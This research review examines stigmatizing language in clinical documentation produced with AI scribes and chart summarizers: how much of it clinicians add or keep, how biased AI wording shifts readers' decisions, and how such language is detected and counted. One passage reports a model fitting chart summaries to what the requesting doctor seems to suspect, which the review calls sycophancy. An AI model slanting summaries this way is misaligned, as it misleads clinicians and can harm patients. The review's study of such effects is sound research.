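Some of the added terms are much more likely to be judgmental. "Reluctant", "refused", "refuses", "adamant", "anger", "angry", "agitated", "unreliable", "poor historian" and "nonadherence" account for 359 additions, which is 5 percent of the total, or about one for every 185 sections. A few of these will also be innocent, such as "unreliable" describing a bus service, but some of the 872 additions of rarer terms must be harsh. Clinicians do seem to add judgmental words to notes that lacked them, but probably far fewer than 7,253.

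A different list of terms would have produced a different rate. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Stigmatizing Language Lexicons*, compared four published lexicons and found 321 different terms, of which only 45 were in more than one. All four contained "unwilling", "noncompliant" and "nonadherent". None of those three is among the 30 terms that Irvine's clinicians added most often, so the words that researchers agree on most contributed little to the rise. The Irvine team regards its rates as consistent with earlier studies of notes written by people, but the rates in those studies vary so widely that almost any result would be consistent with them. Himmelstein and colleagues, who found a far lower rate, deliberately used only terms that were well documented in the literature and expected to miss some others.

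A lexicon also misses some stigmatizing language. "Denies" isn't among the 30 most frequently added terms, although clinicians at Irvine say they often add which symptoms a patient does not have. The lexicon therefore probably leaves the word out, yet most of the women in the survey that Levander summarizes took it as a sign of disbelief. A list of terms can't detect scare quotes or irrelevant details.

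### Why clinicians change the draft

Clinicians mostly edit for facts. In a hand-coded sample of 713 edits, Guo and colleagues found that 40.0 percent concerned tests, procedures or orders, 30.3 percent symptoms and 27.3 percent medication, though an edit could fall into more than one category. Only 22 edits (3.1 percent) changed the note's empathy or politeness, for example by adding that it was a pleasure to see the patient. The coders had no category for stigma, so they would presumably have counted a change from "hasn't had a colonoscopy" to "refused colonoscopy" under tests.

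To learn why clinicians edit AI drafts, the same group interviewed 30 Irvine clinicians who used a scribe called Abridge. *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) sorts their answers into four aims: accuracy, detail for the specialty, billing and legal requirements, and a professional style. Respect for the patient isn't one of them, but the interviewers worked from five editing patterns they had found earlier, none of which concerned stigma, so clinicians may have had little occasion to bring it up.

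Billing could explain several of the added terms. One clinician said that discussing treatments the patient doesn't end up having is "still time we spent and options we offered", and that recording it justifies the bill. Clinicians would naturally write "declined" for an option the patient turned down. Others said they add detail about how severe an illness is, which would favor adding "uncontrolled" to "diabetes". A neurosurgeon described having to show an insurer that a patient had already tried physical therapy or other conservative treatment before it would approve an operation. In clinical shorthand, such a patient has "failed" that treatment. Clinicians can use these terms without having a low opinion of the patient, though someone reading the note later could still take them that way. In Doximity's *When AI Writes the Medical Record, Who Controls the Stigma?*, Lindsey Ulin, a palliative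 care physician, writes that billing codes and dropdown menus already contain hundreds of stigmatizing terms.

Caution is another likely source, especially for "apparently" and "unsure". Several of the clinicians complained that the scribe turned their guesses into firm diagnoses. One had learned to write "low suspicion for lupus" because "it's not lupus" might be used against a doctor in court. In the companion analysis, Zhou and colleagues counted 6,990 hedges of this kind in passages before clinicians reworded them and 10,381 after. The most frequent change was replacing "likely" with "possibly".

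The raw increase in hedges overstates the change. In sections with any hedging, the reworded passages grew from about 13 words to about 20, so the number of hedges per 100 words barely changed (5.5 before, 5.3 after). The list of hedges also includes common words such as "or" and "if". Still, the swaps and the interviews both suggest that clinicians sometimes restore doubt that the software has dropped. When the doubt concerns a diagnosis, restoring it makes the note more honest. But "apparently" can express doubt about either a missing scan report or the patient's word, and a count of terms can't distinguish between them.

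Clinicians also edit drafts for style. They said that a note shouldn't read like a transcript, and *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) tracks edits at Irvine that replace everyday terms with clinical ones. One interviewee asks patients whether they have black stool and wants the draft to say "patient denies melena", using the medical term. The draft's "black stool" is crude but doesn't suggest disbelief. The clinician introduces "denies", a word many patients dislike, because it sounds professional.

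### Where a draft's words came from

Eight of the 30 terms that clinicians removed most often were not among the 30 they added most often: "demanding", "unpleasant", "narcotics", "unpredictable", "drunk", "skeptical", "refusal" and "non-alcoholic". The Irvine team takes this as a sign that clinicians delete negative descriptions of personality, such as "drunk" and "unpleasant", and add subtler ones about behavior, such as "unreliable".

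That may be right, but these words don't always describe a patient's personality. A patient can have a demanding job or an unpleasant taste in the mouth, and "non-alcoholic" is part of the older name of a common liver disease. Patients may also use such words themselves, as in "I was drunk when I fell." Changing "drunk" to "intoxicated" tidies the language, but a clinician who deletes the word may remove a relevant fact.

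Only a transcript of the consultation could settle such cases, and the comparison doesn't include any. Suppose a draft says that a woman is "skeptical" about a new drug. She may have used the word herself, in which case the draft quotes her accurately. Her doctor may have used it, or the model may have introduced the judgment after she asked three questions about side effects. The 21.4 percent figure doesn't separate these cases, so it measures how often listed terms appear in drafts, not how often the software is responsible for them. The team wants future work to trace terms from the audio to the signed note.

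Clinicians told Guo and colleagues in interviews that the scribe sometimes attributes one person's words to another when relatives, interpreters or staff are in the room. In one visit, it recorded a spouse's transplant history as the patient's. In another, a nurse came in with a message, and the scribe picked up a discussion of chemotherapy orders for somebody else. The same mistake could attribute a husband's drinking to his wife in neutral language, which a lexicon of stigmatizing words would not catch. In *Physician Perspectives on Ambient AI Scribes*, a doctor describes saying a one-line introduction before entering the room so that the scribe gets the patient's pronouns right.

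Clinicians are supposed to catch such errors when they review the draft. Kennedy, in an article on how stigmatizing terms for substance use could pass from models into records, doubts that review will be enough. Model output is partly random, so the terms may appear unpredictably. The same term can be appropriate in one note but not in another, and clinicians who see more patients because of the scribe have less time to consider it. Kennedy did not measure these effects, but the argument fits Irvine's finding that clinicians left about four in five of the draft's listed terms in place, although many of those were harmless and didn't need changing.

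### Compared with what?

Nobody knows what the same clinicians would have written without an AI scribe. A doctor typing from memory might use more judgmental words than either the AI draft or the edited note contains, in which case the software helps even though editing makes its drafts slightly worse. Or the doctor might have written only two short lines, too brief to include a word like "believes". *Beyond Time Saved*, a framework for evaluating such tools, raises a similar question about whether scribes amplify, weaken or shift the stigmatizing patterns already present in notes.

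Li, Zhou and Blackley (2026) compared 6,026 outpatient notes from Mass General Brigham, written before and after the introduction of two AI scribes, Abridge and Nuance's Dragon Ambient eXperience, and matched them within clinicians. With the scribes, histories became longer, their sentences more complex and their wording more predictable. Assessments and plans changed less. The study measured features such as coherence and readability, but not stigmatizing language. More predictable wording could mean fewer personal jibes or more stock phrases such as "poor historian". Searching the same notes for a list of stigmatizing terms would be a simple way to start to find out.

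Li and colleagues also found that the effects differed between the two products. The Irvine team did not break down its counts of stigmatizing language by vendor. In the companion data on hedging, one vendor accounts for three quarters of the sections. If the split is similar here, the pooled 21.4 percent mostly reflects one product, and the other could be much better or worse.

The team also did not compare groups of patients. An AI scribe could narrow the racial gap that most earlier studies found if its drafts are more uniform than what clinicians write, or the gap could reappear in clinicians' edits. An overall change of 2.6 percentage points is compatible with either outcome. Differences between clinicians matter too. Himmelstein and colleagues found less stigmatizing language in notes by more experienced physicians. If a few clinicians made most of the additions at Irvine, a hospital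 could talk to them directly.

According to *Beyond Time Saved*, most published evaluations of scribes involve English-speaking patients and straightforward visits. There is less evidence about conversations that run through an interpreter or a relative. In those conversations, it is hardest to tell who said what, and a clinician is perhaps most likely to write "poor historian" about someone who simply speaks another language.

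### Summaries of the chart

Hospitals also use models to summarize a patient's old notes, which already contain colleagues' opinions. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians in San Diego tried a summarizing tool built into the record system and based on the original GPT-4 of March 2023. They wrote comments on 147 summaries, praising the tool in 71 comments and noting missing information in 46. One comment concerned bias. The summary had left out a severe premenstrual disorder for which the patient had changed medication, and the physician wondered whether the model tends to overlook women's symptoms.

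None of the published feedback categories concerns judgmental wording. That is only weak reassurance, because the physicians weren't asked to look for it and were busy checking whether the summary was accurate. Physicians who see "noncompliant" in a summary and know it was in the chart may not consider it an error.

*Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025) comes closest to the missing test on clinical notes. It presents a nine-item form for rating AI summaries, developed at the University of Wisconsin, that includes an item on stigmatizing language. Seven physicians, trained with examples and given guidance on biased wording, used the form to rate summaries of real notes. They judged whether stigmatizing language was present in the notes as well as the summaries, and agreed completely on 61 percent of the notes and 87 percent of the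 summaries.

Those percentages measure agreement, and the paper gives no rate of stigmatizing language for either kind of text. Raters agree more easily when there is little to find, so the higher figure might mean that the models dropped much of the stigmatizing language. It might equally reflect length, since the notes for a typical patient ran to about 3,000 words and the summary to about 330, which gave raters far less text to disagree about. Even a published rate would be a poor guide to ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately instructed some of the models to write bad summaries. But both the notes and the summaries were rated, so a simple cross-tabulation for the GPT-4o summaries written with error-free instructions would show how often stigmatizing language in a chart reached the summary.

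## How AI wording influences the people who read it

If an AI summary repeats "noncompliant" from a chart, the next reader may be a doctor who has no time to open the original notes. Goddu and colleagues showed that such wording lowers readers' opinion of a patient when a person wrote it. A model's wording should have the same effect when readers don't know that a model wrote it. A colleague who opens a signed note, for instance, can't tell which sentences an ambient scribe drafted. The effect is harder to predict when the record system labels a summary as AI-generated, because readers may trust software more or less than they trust a colleague.

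### An instruction or a flag

The closest experiment tested AI advice rather than AI summaries. For *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) recruited 438 clinicians and 516 lay people. Each participant read eight summaries of calls to a fictional crisis hotline, each about a man in a mental health emergency, and chose between sending medical help and calling the police. The researchers told participants to call the police only if the man might turn violent. They randomly varied whether each summary described him as Black or white and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim.

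One group had no AI advice. The others saw output from one of two versions of GPT-2, an early language model. Adam and colleagues had biased one version by training it on 2,000 short sentences, so that it favored calling the police much more often for Black and Muslim men. The other version treated all groups alike. Some participants saw the output worded as an instruction ("our model thinks you should call for police help") and others as a flag ("our model has flagged this call for risk of violence"). The table gives the odds ratios for calling the police.

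| | No AI | Biased model, instruction | Biased model, flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, Black men against white men | 0.84 | 1.54 | 1.12 |
| Clinicians, Muslim men against religion not mentioned | 0.85 | 1.49 | 0.79 |
| Lay people, Black men against white men | 1.10 | 1.55 | 1.02 |
| Lay people, Muslim men against religion not mentioned | 0.73 | 1.72 | 0.83 |

Only the ratios for the instruction differ from 1 by more than chance would explain. A ratio of 1.54 would mean, for example, that if clinicians called the police for 30 in 100 white men, they would call for about 40 in 100 Black men in the same situation. Clinical experience did little to reduce the effect.

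Adam and colleagues conclude that people can still use their own judgment when a model only flags a risk. The evidence is strong that wording affected whether clinicians followed the biased model. Their odds of calling the police were 2.8 times as high when its output instructed them to, but no higher when it only flagged a risk. The evidence on the racial gap is weaker, since the difference between the clinicians' ratios of 1.54 and 1.12 is small enough to be chance.

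Clinicians did follow flags from the unbiased model to some extent (odds ratio 1.57). The researchers suggest that the biased model recommended calling the police so often that clinicians stopped finding it reasonable. A doctor who reads a single summary calling a patient "combative" can't see such a pattern.

A chart summary usually describes a patient without telling the doctor what to do, so it is more like the flag than the instruction, which is somewhat reassuring. But participants could check the flag against the whole call summary, whereas a doctor may read an AI summary instead of the notes. Adam and colleagues also didn't vary how harshly the call summaries described the men, even though those summaries are the part of their experiment most like a chart summary.

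### Writing with a model's suggestions

Clinicians who edit an AI draft are writing as well as reading. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 US adults to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About two thirds had a writing assistant, based on the language model GPT-3, that suggested a continuation whenever they paused. Hidden instructions made its suggestions favorable to social media for one group and critical of it for another.

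People with an assistant were about twice as likely to argue its side as people who wrote alone. The opinions in their posts shifted by half a standard deviation, and their answers in a later survey shifted by about a fifth. In that survey, 45 percent of those with the favorable assistant said that social media is good for society, against 35 percent of those without an assistant. Copying suggestions can't explain all of this, because participants wrote 63 percent of their sentences without accepting any. Few participants noticed the slant, and even among those whose views the assistant opposed, only 30 percent recognized that its suggestions were unbalanced.

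A larger successor, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, reports two experiments with 2,582 people. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* reports a shift of roughly half a point on a five-point scale, on topics such as the death penalty, even among people who accepted none of the AI's text. One of the researchers told Scientific American that warnings made no difference, whether they came before or after the task.

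*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers a possible explanation. People who write with AI suggestions spend less effort retrieving ideas from memory and more evaluating and elaborating on the suggestions. Similarly, a doctor who reads in a draft that a patient was "skeptical" about a new drug may consider whether the sentence is acceptable rather than how she would have described the patient. The length of the draft could also matter, since AI scribes write whole sections and *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024) cites research suggesting that longer suggestions influence opinions more.

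The effect on a doctor would probably be smaller than in these experiments, because she has just met the patient she is writing about, while the participants were writing about general issues. The researchers also made the assistants one-sided on purpose, and AI scribes aren't designed to argue against patients.

### Errors that outlast the software

In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) tested whether people keep making a model's mistakes after they stop using it. Participants judged whether images of tissue contained more dark or light cells, which supposedly showed whether a patient had an invented disease. A simulated AI labelled each image "positive" or "negative". It was right about most images but always wrong about those with 40 percent dark and 60 percent light cells (for half of the participants, 60 percent dark and 40 percent light).

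In the third experiment, 197 people recruited online did the task both with and without the AI. Those who started with the AI misjudged 37 percent of the problem images, compared with 7 percent for those who started without it. When those who had started with the AI continued without it, they still misjudged 33 percent. The carryover was smaller in the second experiment, where the error rate without the AI was 18 percent for people who had used it and 5 percent for those who never had. In the third experiment, 81 percent of participants said they had noticed mistakes in the AI's advice, so noticing mistakes did not reliably protect them from making errors.

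These conditions differ greatly from reading a chart summary. The participants were students and online volunteers, the labels didn't describe anyone's character, and they did the task without the AI in the same session in which they had used it. There is slight evidence that clinicians can change in a similar way. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes a case study by Kwong and colleagues, in which a group of clinicians unintentionally changed how they made decisions after repeatedly seeing a model's predictions. If wording has the same effect, a doctor who reads "noncompliant" in summaries all morning might use the word that afternoon for a patient whose summary didn't contain it.

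In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, warnings reduced how much of an AI's bias people acquired, which they did not do in the writing experiments. A warning may help more when people can check the AI's answer, as they can by looking at the cells again. But a doctor can't tell from the summary alone whether "noncompliant" is fair.

### Whether it matters that a model wrote it

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) separated the effect of an answer's actual source from the effect of its label. They showed people 12 faces for half a second and asked whether the group looked more sad or more happy. Participants then saw an answer from either an AI or another person and could change their own. In some groups, the researchers lied about whether the answer came from an AI or a person. The table shows how often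 participants changed their answer when the other one disagreed.

| Actual source | Labelled as AI | Labelled as a person |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 33% | 17% |
| Person | 32% | 11% |

The label made much more difference than the actual source. A doctor might likewise give more weight to "unreliable" in an AI summary than in a colleague's note. But the label's influence could be weaker in a clinic, or even reversed, because a doctor has good reason to trust a colleague who examined the patient, whereas participants had no reason to think a stranger could judge 12 faces better than they could.

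### AI-written text about people

*Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* tested text closer to the language of a note. ChatGPT wrote short descriptions of characters that reinforced gender stereotypes, challenged them or stayed neutral. Readers then chose traits for men and women, and the descriptions strongly increased or reversed the stereotypes in their choices. However, the researchers built each description from three traits and then asked readers to choose three, so the descriptions nearly supplied the answers.

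In *Exposure to Content Written by Large Language Models Can Reduce Stigma*, Mittal, Shah and colleagues (2025) studied how text about opioid use disorder affects stigma. They took eight questions from Reddit and randomly assigned 2,141 US adults to read GPT-4's answers, the most upvoted human comments, or nothing. They didn't tell readers who had written the text. The table shows the change in attitudes on a 1-to-5 scale, with a positive change meaning less stigma.

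| Attitude toward | GPT-4 | Reddit comments | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medication for addiction | +0.25 | +0.01 | +0.11 |
| People with opioid use disorder | +0.06 | −0.11 | +0.02 |
| The disorder itself, including the chance of recovery | −0.23 | −0.44 | −0.16 |

GPT-4's answers did better than the Reddit comments on all three attitudes. Compared with reading nothing, they improved attitudes toward medication by about 0.14 points, or 3 percent of the scale's range. They made no detectable difference to attitudes toward people with the disorder, and slightly worsened attitudes toward the disorder itself. Another 107 people took part every day for two weeks. Attitudes toward medication improved by 0.44 points among those who read GPT-4's answers and by 0.09 among those who read nothing. The other differences between these two groups could be due to chance.

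Readers who started with very favorable attitudes became less favorable after reading GPT-4's answers. Mittal and colleagues see this as a possible harm, but the drop could also have occurred because people who give an extreme answer once tend to give a milder one the next time, whatever they read in between.

The texts in this experiment had different writers, so they differed in content as well as tone. GPT-4's answers, for instance, were more optimistic and supportive. The experiment therefore did not compare stigmatizing with destigmatizing text, although De Vries and Schaub describe it that way. It shows that AI text can reduce some stigma among members of the public, but not how a single use of the word "addict" in such a text affects a reader, let alone a clinician.

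### How an accurate summary can steer a decision

Katherine Goodman, Paul Yi and Daniel Morgan argued in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2024 that an AI-written summary of a patient's chart can influence a doctor even if it contains no errors and nobody intended it to. The same chart can be summarized accurately in many ways that differ in length, order and tone, and research on framing has shown that such differences can change clinical decisions.

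EHRIntelligence's *Safeguards Needed for Generative AI EHR Data Summarization* describes a demonstration by Goodman and her co-authors. ChatGPT-4 listed different conditions and emphasized different parts of the patient's history when given the same discharge documents and the same prompt several times. Its summaries of earlier admissions also changed depending on whether the prompt mentioned concern about a heart attack or pneumonia. The researchers call this sycophancy, a model's tendency to fit its answer to what the user seems to expect. A doctor who asks for a summary because she suspects drug-seeking might likewise get one that supports her suspicion.

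The man with knee pain shows how this could produce stigma. One summary might begin, "48-year-old man with three months of knee pain despite six weeks of physical therapy." Another might begin, "48-year-old man with obesity who has not started aquatic therapy and declined a weight management referral." Both would pass a check for factual errors, and neither uses a harsh word, but the second makes it easier for the reader to blame him.

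In another of their examples, the summary contained an actual error. A chest X-ray report mentioned chills and a dry cough, and the summary added "fever", which could lead a doctor to diagnose pneumonia. Comparing the summary with its source would catch that mistake but wouldn't show whether the emphasis was fair. Goodman and her co-authors therefore wanted standards that go beyond accuracy, and clinical tests before wide use. They also expected that the US would not regulate most summarizing tools as medical devices, because these tools produce general text instead of specific predictions.

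They did not test how doctors react to different summaries. Some evidence comes from shoppers in another version of the study by Alessa and colleagues, *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*. According to The University Network's *Chatbot Bias Can Sway What You Buy, UC San Diego Study Finds*, 70 people read either product reviews or AI summaries of them. They said they would buy the product in 84 percent of cases after reading a summary and 52 percent after reading the original review. The paper calls this 32 percent more likely, but the gap is 32 percentage points, a relative increase of 62 percent.

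The effect is large, though some of it may come from reading a shorter text, since no group read summaries written by people. It also favored the product. A chart summary could similarly favor the patient if it left out a colleague's hostile remarks.

Presentation affects doctors' work too. *The Effect of Information Summarisation and Visualisation Versus Access to More Notes* (Steinsbekk, Emén and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of format rather than tone. Physicians wrote better case summaries and care plans when they received summarized and visualized information, but access to more notes alone didn't help.

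### The trial that is missing

No trial from 2025 or 2026 appears to have varied the tone of an AI summary and recorded what clinicians decided. *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* comes close in design. Fifty physicians planned care for a patient with chest pain and could revise their plans with AI help, but the researchers varied the patient (a white man or a Black woman), not the AI's wording. UCLA's trial, *Epic Generative Artificial Intelligence Chart Summarization Tool*, gives half of 284 physicians AI summaries of real charts, mainly to find out whether the tool reduces their mental workload.

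Other researchers ask clinicians to rate summaries. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians rarely perceived bias in either kind. But raters may miss wording that influences them, since many readers of the stigmatizing note about Mr. R noticed nothing wrong with it.

Researchers could adapt the two notes about Mr. R to fill this gap. They would give each clinician either a neutral or a stigmatizing summary of the same chart, say that either software or a colleague wrote it, and let only half of the clinicians open the full notes. Comparing the clinicians' treatment choices would show whether the wording matters, whether the label changes its effect, and whether access to the notes protects the patient.

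### From one note to the next model

Suppose a doctor writes that a man with knee pain "refused" a referral, and a model repeats the word in a summary. The next doctor reads the summary, decides against a scan and writes a new note that calls him "resistant to treatment". At the following visit, the model summarizes both notes. This feedback loop occurs within one patient's record and requires no retraining. A slower loop occurs if a developer uses such notes to train the next model, and their wording could then affect other patients.

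| Link | Tested or inferred | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Note to AI summary | Inferred | Models change emphasis and tone in other texts, but nobody has counted stigmatizing terms in clinical notes and their summaries |
| Note to AI recommendation | Tested on invented cases | Huang and colleagues found less intensive care after stigmatizing notes |
| AI recommendation to clinician's decision | Tested on invented calls | Adam and colleagues found that clinicians followed biased instructions |
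| AI summary to clinician's decision | Inferred | Human-written notes shift trainees' treatment choices |
| AI draft to signed note | Tested in real care | Clinicians kept most listed terms and added more, according to *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation* |
| Reading a harsh summary to writing a harsher note | Inferred | Writing assistants shift what people write about social issues |
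| Notes to the next model | Tested in a small model, inferred for chatbots | Liu and colleagues reduced a racial gap by removing listed terms from the training notes |

Nobody has followed the same wording through all these links. Glickman and Sharot came closest to testing the whole loop, using the task about sad and happy faces. Half of the sets of faces were sadder, but their first 50 participants chose "more sad" 53 percent of the time. A neural network trained on those answers chose it 65 percent of the time. New participants chose it 50 percent of the time at the start, averaged 56 percent while they worked with the network and reached 61 percent in the last block. When people took the network's place, the bias did not grow.

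The network amplified the bias because the answers it learned from were inconsistent. When the researchers trained it on correct labels with 3 percent switched toward "sad", it reproduced a 3-point bias. When they used random labels biased in the same direction, it classified every set as sad. Random labels leave a network nothing to learn except that "sad" is slightly more common. Because training rewards correct answers, the network learns to always answer "sad", which is right 53 percent of the time. Answering "sad" at random in 53 percent of cases would be right only 0.53² + 0.47², or about 50.2 percent of the time.

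Clinicians probably judge patients' credibility inconsistently, so a model trained to predict their judgments could exaggerate a prejudice they share. The risk is less clear for a model that writes notes. A model that picks words partly at random tends to reproduce a bias without exaggerating it, but at temperature zero, where it always picks the most likely word, it could exaggerate the bias.

Glickman and Sharot did not train a second network on the new participants' answers, so the claim that the bias would keep growing is an inference. In a hospital, it would grow only if each round put more stigmatizing language into the record than the one before, and a model that softens the language of its sources or a doctor who edits carefully could prevent that. The influence can also be beneficial. In a separate task, participants estimated what percentage of dots were moving to the right, and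 working with an accurate algorithm reduced the average error in their own estimates from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. They gave each estimate before seeing the algorithm's answer, so they had learned from it rather than copied it.

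## How to measure reproduction and amplification

To find out whether a model repeats, removes or adds stigmatizing language, researchers have to identify that language in both the source and the output. Reading tens of thousands of notes by hand is impractical, so they use software, and its mistakes affect every rate they calculate. Comparing a model's decisions with those of clinicians also requires putting both on the same scale.

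### Lexicons, classifiers and prompts

A lexicon search is fast, and it's easy to see why it flagged a note, but it ignores context. A trained classifier learns from phrases people have labelled and can take context into account. A prompted model is a general language model given instructions, and sometimes a few examples, but no further training.

Harrigian and colleagues measured how much the surrounding words help classify a term. Their software searched for listed terms and then classified each hit, using up to ten words on either side. For comparison, they gave every term the label it most often had in their training data, which is roughly the best a lexicon can do. The table shows the macro F1 scores for discharge summaries from a Boston hospital. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the individual labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one.

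| Task | Usual label for each term | Classifier trained on Boston notes | Classifier trained on Johns Hopkins notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility and obstinacy | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Compliance | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Descriptors of demeanor | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.81 |

Context helped most with credibility terms such as "claims", which may be about insurance, and least with descriptors such as "unkempt", which is almost always negative. For descriptors, the classifier from the other hospital did no better than a local list of each term's usual label.

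Part of the loss came from errors about whom a phrase described. Intensive care patents often can't speak for themselves, so their notes say more about relatives, and the Johns Hopkins classifier counted remarks about relatives as remarks about patients. Hypotheticals ("if the patient declines") and mixed descriptions ("disinhibited, but charming") also caused errors, even at the hospital where the classifiers were trained. A detector trained on clinicians' notes may well be less accurate on a model's summaries, which are another kind of text.

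In *Application of CARE-SD text classifier tools*, Walker, Love and colleagues (2025) used one classifier to find labels such as "abuser" and another to find doubt markers such as "claimed". The first classified about 81 percent of test sentences correctly and the second about 86 percent, while human annotators agreed on 87 percent in both tasks. The doubt classifier missed 29 percent of the sentences that annotators had marked as doubting. Its false alarms would offset some of these misses, but its total would still be about 17 percent too low on similar text.

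Walker and colleagues found over five times as many doubt markers per chart from social workers as from physicians. Social workers may be more skeptical, but their notes probably also contain more reported speech, which gives a classifier more chances to mislabel a neutral "claimed" as doubt.

Prompted models need far fewer labelled examples than trained classifiers. *Efficient Detection of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic Health Records via In-Context Learning* reports tests on the Boston phrases that Harrigian and colleagues labelled. The best prompted model reached an F1 score of 0.858 with no examples and 0.901 with 32. The best trained classifier reached 0.931, but it needed 3,543 labelled phrases.

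These scores are less impressive because 64 percent of the phrases were stigmatizing. A program that labeled every phrase stigmatizing would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.64, for an F1 score of 0.78. Every phrase also contained a listed term, so the test measures how well a model judges phrases with those terms, not whether it can find unlisted stigmatizing language.

Xavier and colleagues gave two small Llama models whole notes instead, 3,643 in total, 49 percent of them stigmatizing. Across 12 combinations of model size, temperature and prompt, accuracy ranged from 51.9 to 70.2 percent. Labeling every note neutral would have been 51.1 percent accurate. The most accurate combination caught 94.1 percent of the stigmatizing notes but correctly labeled only 47.4 percent of the neutral ones. Many of its false alarms were probably like those the researchers describe in long, dense notes,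 where models mistook plain accounts of severe illness for judgment.

Adding six examples to the prompt raised the share of notes that the larger model flagged from 8 percent to 73 percent at the lowest temperature. A researcher using this model to estimate how common stigmatizing language is could have reported either figure, depending on the prompt.

The prompted models in both studies were small enough to run on the researchers' own computers, partly because privacy rules can prevent researchers from sending patient notes to outside companies. The strongest models of late 2026 would very likely do better, but they would still need to be tested on labelled notes, and retested after any change to the prompt.

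### Rare wording and false alarms

*Detecting stigmatizing language in clinical notes with large language models* reports the highest accuracy. A version of Llama 3 trained to find stigmatizing language about substance use correctly classified 97.2 percent of held-out notes and 97.9 percent of notes from a second hospital system, the University of Wisconsin's. In both samples, about half the notes contained stigmatizing language.

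Only 0.72 percent of the full set of 288,130 Wisconsin notes contained stigmatizing language. The macro F1 score was 0.759 on this set, compared with 0.978 on the balanced sample, because stigmatizing notes were so rare, not because the model had become worse at judging individual notes. The published scores imply that it wrongly flagged only a little over 1 percent of the 286,058 neutral notes, but that comes to about 3,600 false alarms against about 2,000 correct flags, so roughly two in three flagged notes were neutral.

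Researchers can correct a count for such errors if they know how often the detector makes them:

true share = (flagged share − f) / (s − f)

Here s is the share of stigmatizing texts that the detector catches, and f is the share of neutral texts that it wrongly flags. In Wisconsin, the formula would reduce a flagged share of about 1.9 percent to the true 0.7 percent. The formula only works if s and f are measured on the same kind of text that is being counted. To measure them for a study of AI summaries, people would have to label a random sample of those summaries by hand.

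The trained model's lead over keyword search is also smaller than it seems. The keyword program scored 0.680 on the held-out notes, but it checked each note one word at a time, so it would miss two-word terms such as "alcohol abuse". The researchers had found the stigmatizing notes by searching for listed terms, so a search for whole phrases would have caught all of them. Judging by the makeup of the test set, it would have classified about 86 percent of the notes correctly.

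The trained model's main advantage is that it can recognize harmless uses, such as a "junky" cough. On notes that contained a listed term, its macro F1 score was 0.896, compared with 0.690 for the same model given written guidelines instead of extra training.

### What the labels leave open

All these scores measure agreement with labels that people chose. In the Llama 3 study, the researchers counted notes without a listed term as neutral, so when the model flagged an unlisted phrase such as "drug-seeking behavior", it counted as an error. An addiction specialist reviewed 93 of the trained model's false alarms and judged that 10 of the notes were in fact stigmatizing. Asking the model to explain itself would not have settled which notes were stigmatizing, because it reversed its answer in 45 of the 93 cases.

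Researchers usually check labels by having two people rate the same texts. They report kappa, which adjusts for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two of Harrigian and colleagues' raters agreed on 87.6 percent of the Boston phrases about credibility. They would have agreed on about 44 percent by chance, given how often each used the different labels, so kappa is (0.876 − 0.44) / (1 − 0.44), or about 0.78. Kappa was 0.87 for compliance and 0.90 for descriptors. Walker and colleagues report 0.73 for doubt markers and 0.74 for stigmatizing labels. These values are good by the usual standards, but agreement was lowest for doubt in both studies.

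A high kappa shows that raters can apply the same guide consistently, but not that the guide is right. Harrigian and colleagues' raters were a clinician and two research assistants, and the researchers acknowledge that patients may see the same words differently. *From Context to Care*, a commentary on the prompting study, adds caregivers and communities to the groups whose use of language differs. Two teams could train their raters to follow opposite rules about "denies", and each could reach a kappa of 0.9 and build a detector that is 97 percent accurate by its own labels.

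Xue, Chayko and Singh (2026), in *Stigmatizing Language in Gender-Expansive Patient Records*, show that the definition of stigmatizing language affects both how much of it is found and how accurately it is detected. They labelled 754 notes with a kappa of 0.85. About half the notes concerned transgender, nonbinary and other gender-expansive patients. When misgendering (referring to a patient by the wrong gender) counted as stigmatizing, 43.4 percent of the notes were stigmatizing and their best detector was 82.8 percent accurate. When it didn't count, 33.4 percent of the notes were stigmatizing and the best detector was 88.1 percent accurate.

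When misgendering was included, this detector's false alarm rate also differed by nearly 16 percentage points between gender-expansive patients and others. The test set had only 151 notes, so the exact gap is uncertain, but a gap of that size could create or hide a difference between groups. Xue and colleagues reduced the gap to under 7 points by using a separate cutoff for each group. Any study that compares groups of patients should check its detector's errors for each group.

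### Retention and introduction

Once both the source and the output have labels, two rates describe what rewriting did to the wording. The retention rate, r, is the share of texts with stigmatizing language that still contain it afterward. The introduction rate, q, is the share of texts without it that contain it afterward. If p is the share of source texts affected, the share after rewriting is

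rp + q(1 − p)

The counts of AI drafts and signed sections in *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation* provide an example. Of 14,207 drafts with a listed term, 11,836 still had one after editing, so r is 0.833. Of 52,090 drafts without one, 4,074 gained one, so q is 0.078. With 21.4 percent of drafts affected at the start, the share after editing is

0.833 × 0.214 + 0.078 × 0.786 ≈ 0.240, or 24.0 percent.

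If someone then edited the signed sections in the same way, the share would rise to 25.9 percent, and after another round to 27.4 percent. It would stop rising when as many sections gained a listed term as lost their last one, which happens at

q / (1 − r + q) = 0.078 / (0.167 + 0.078) ≈ 0.32

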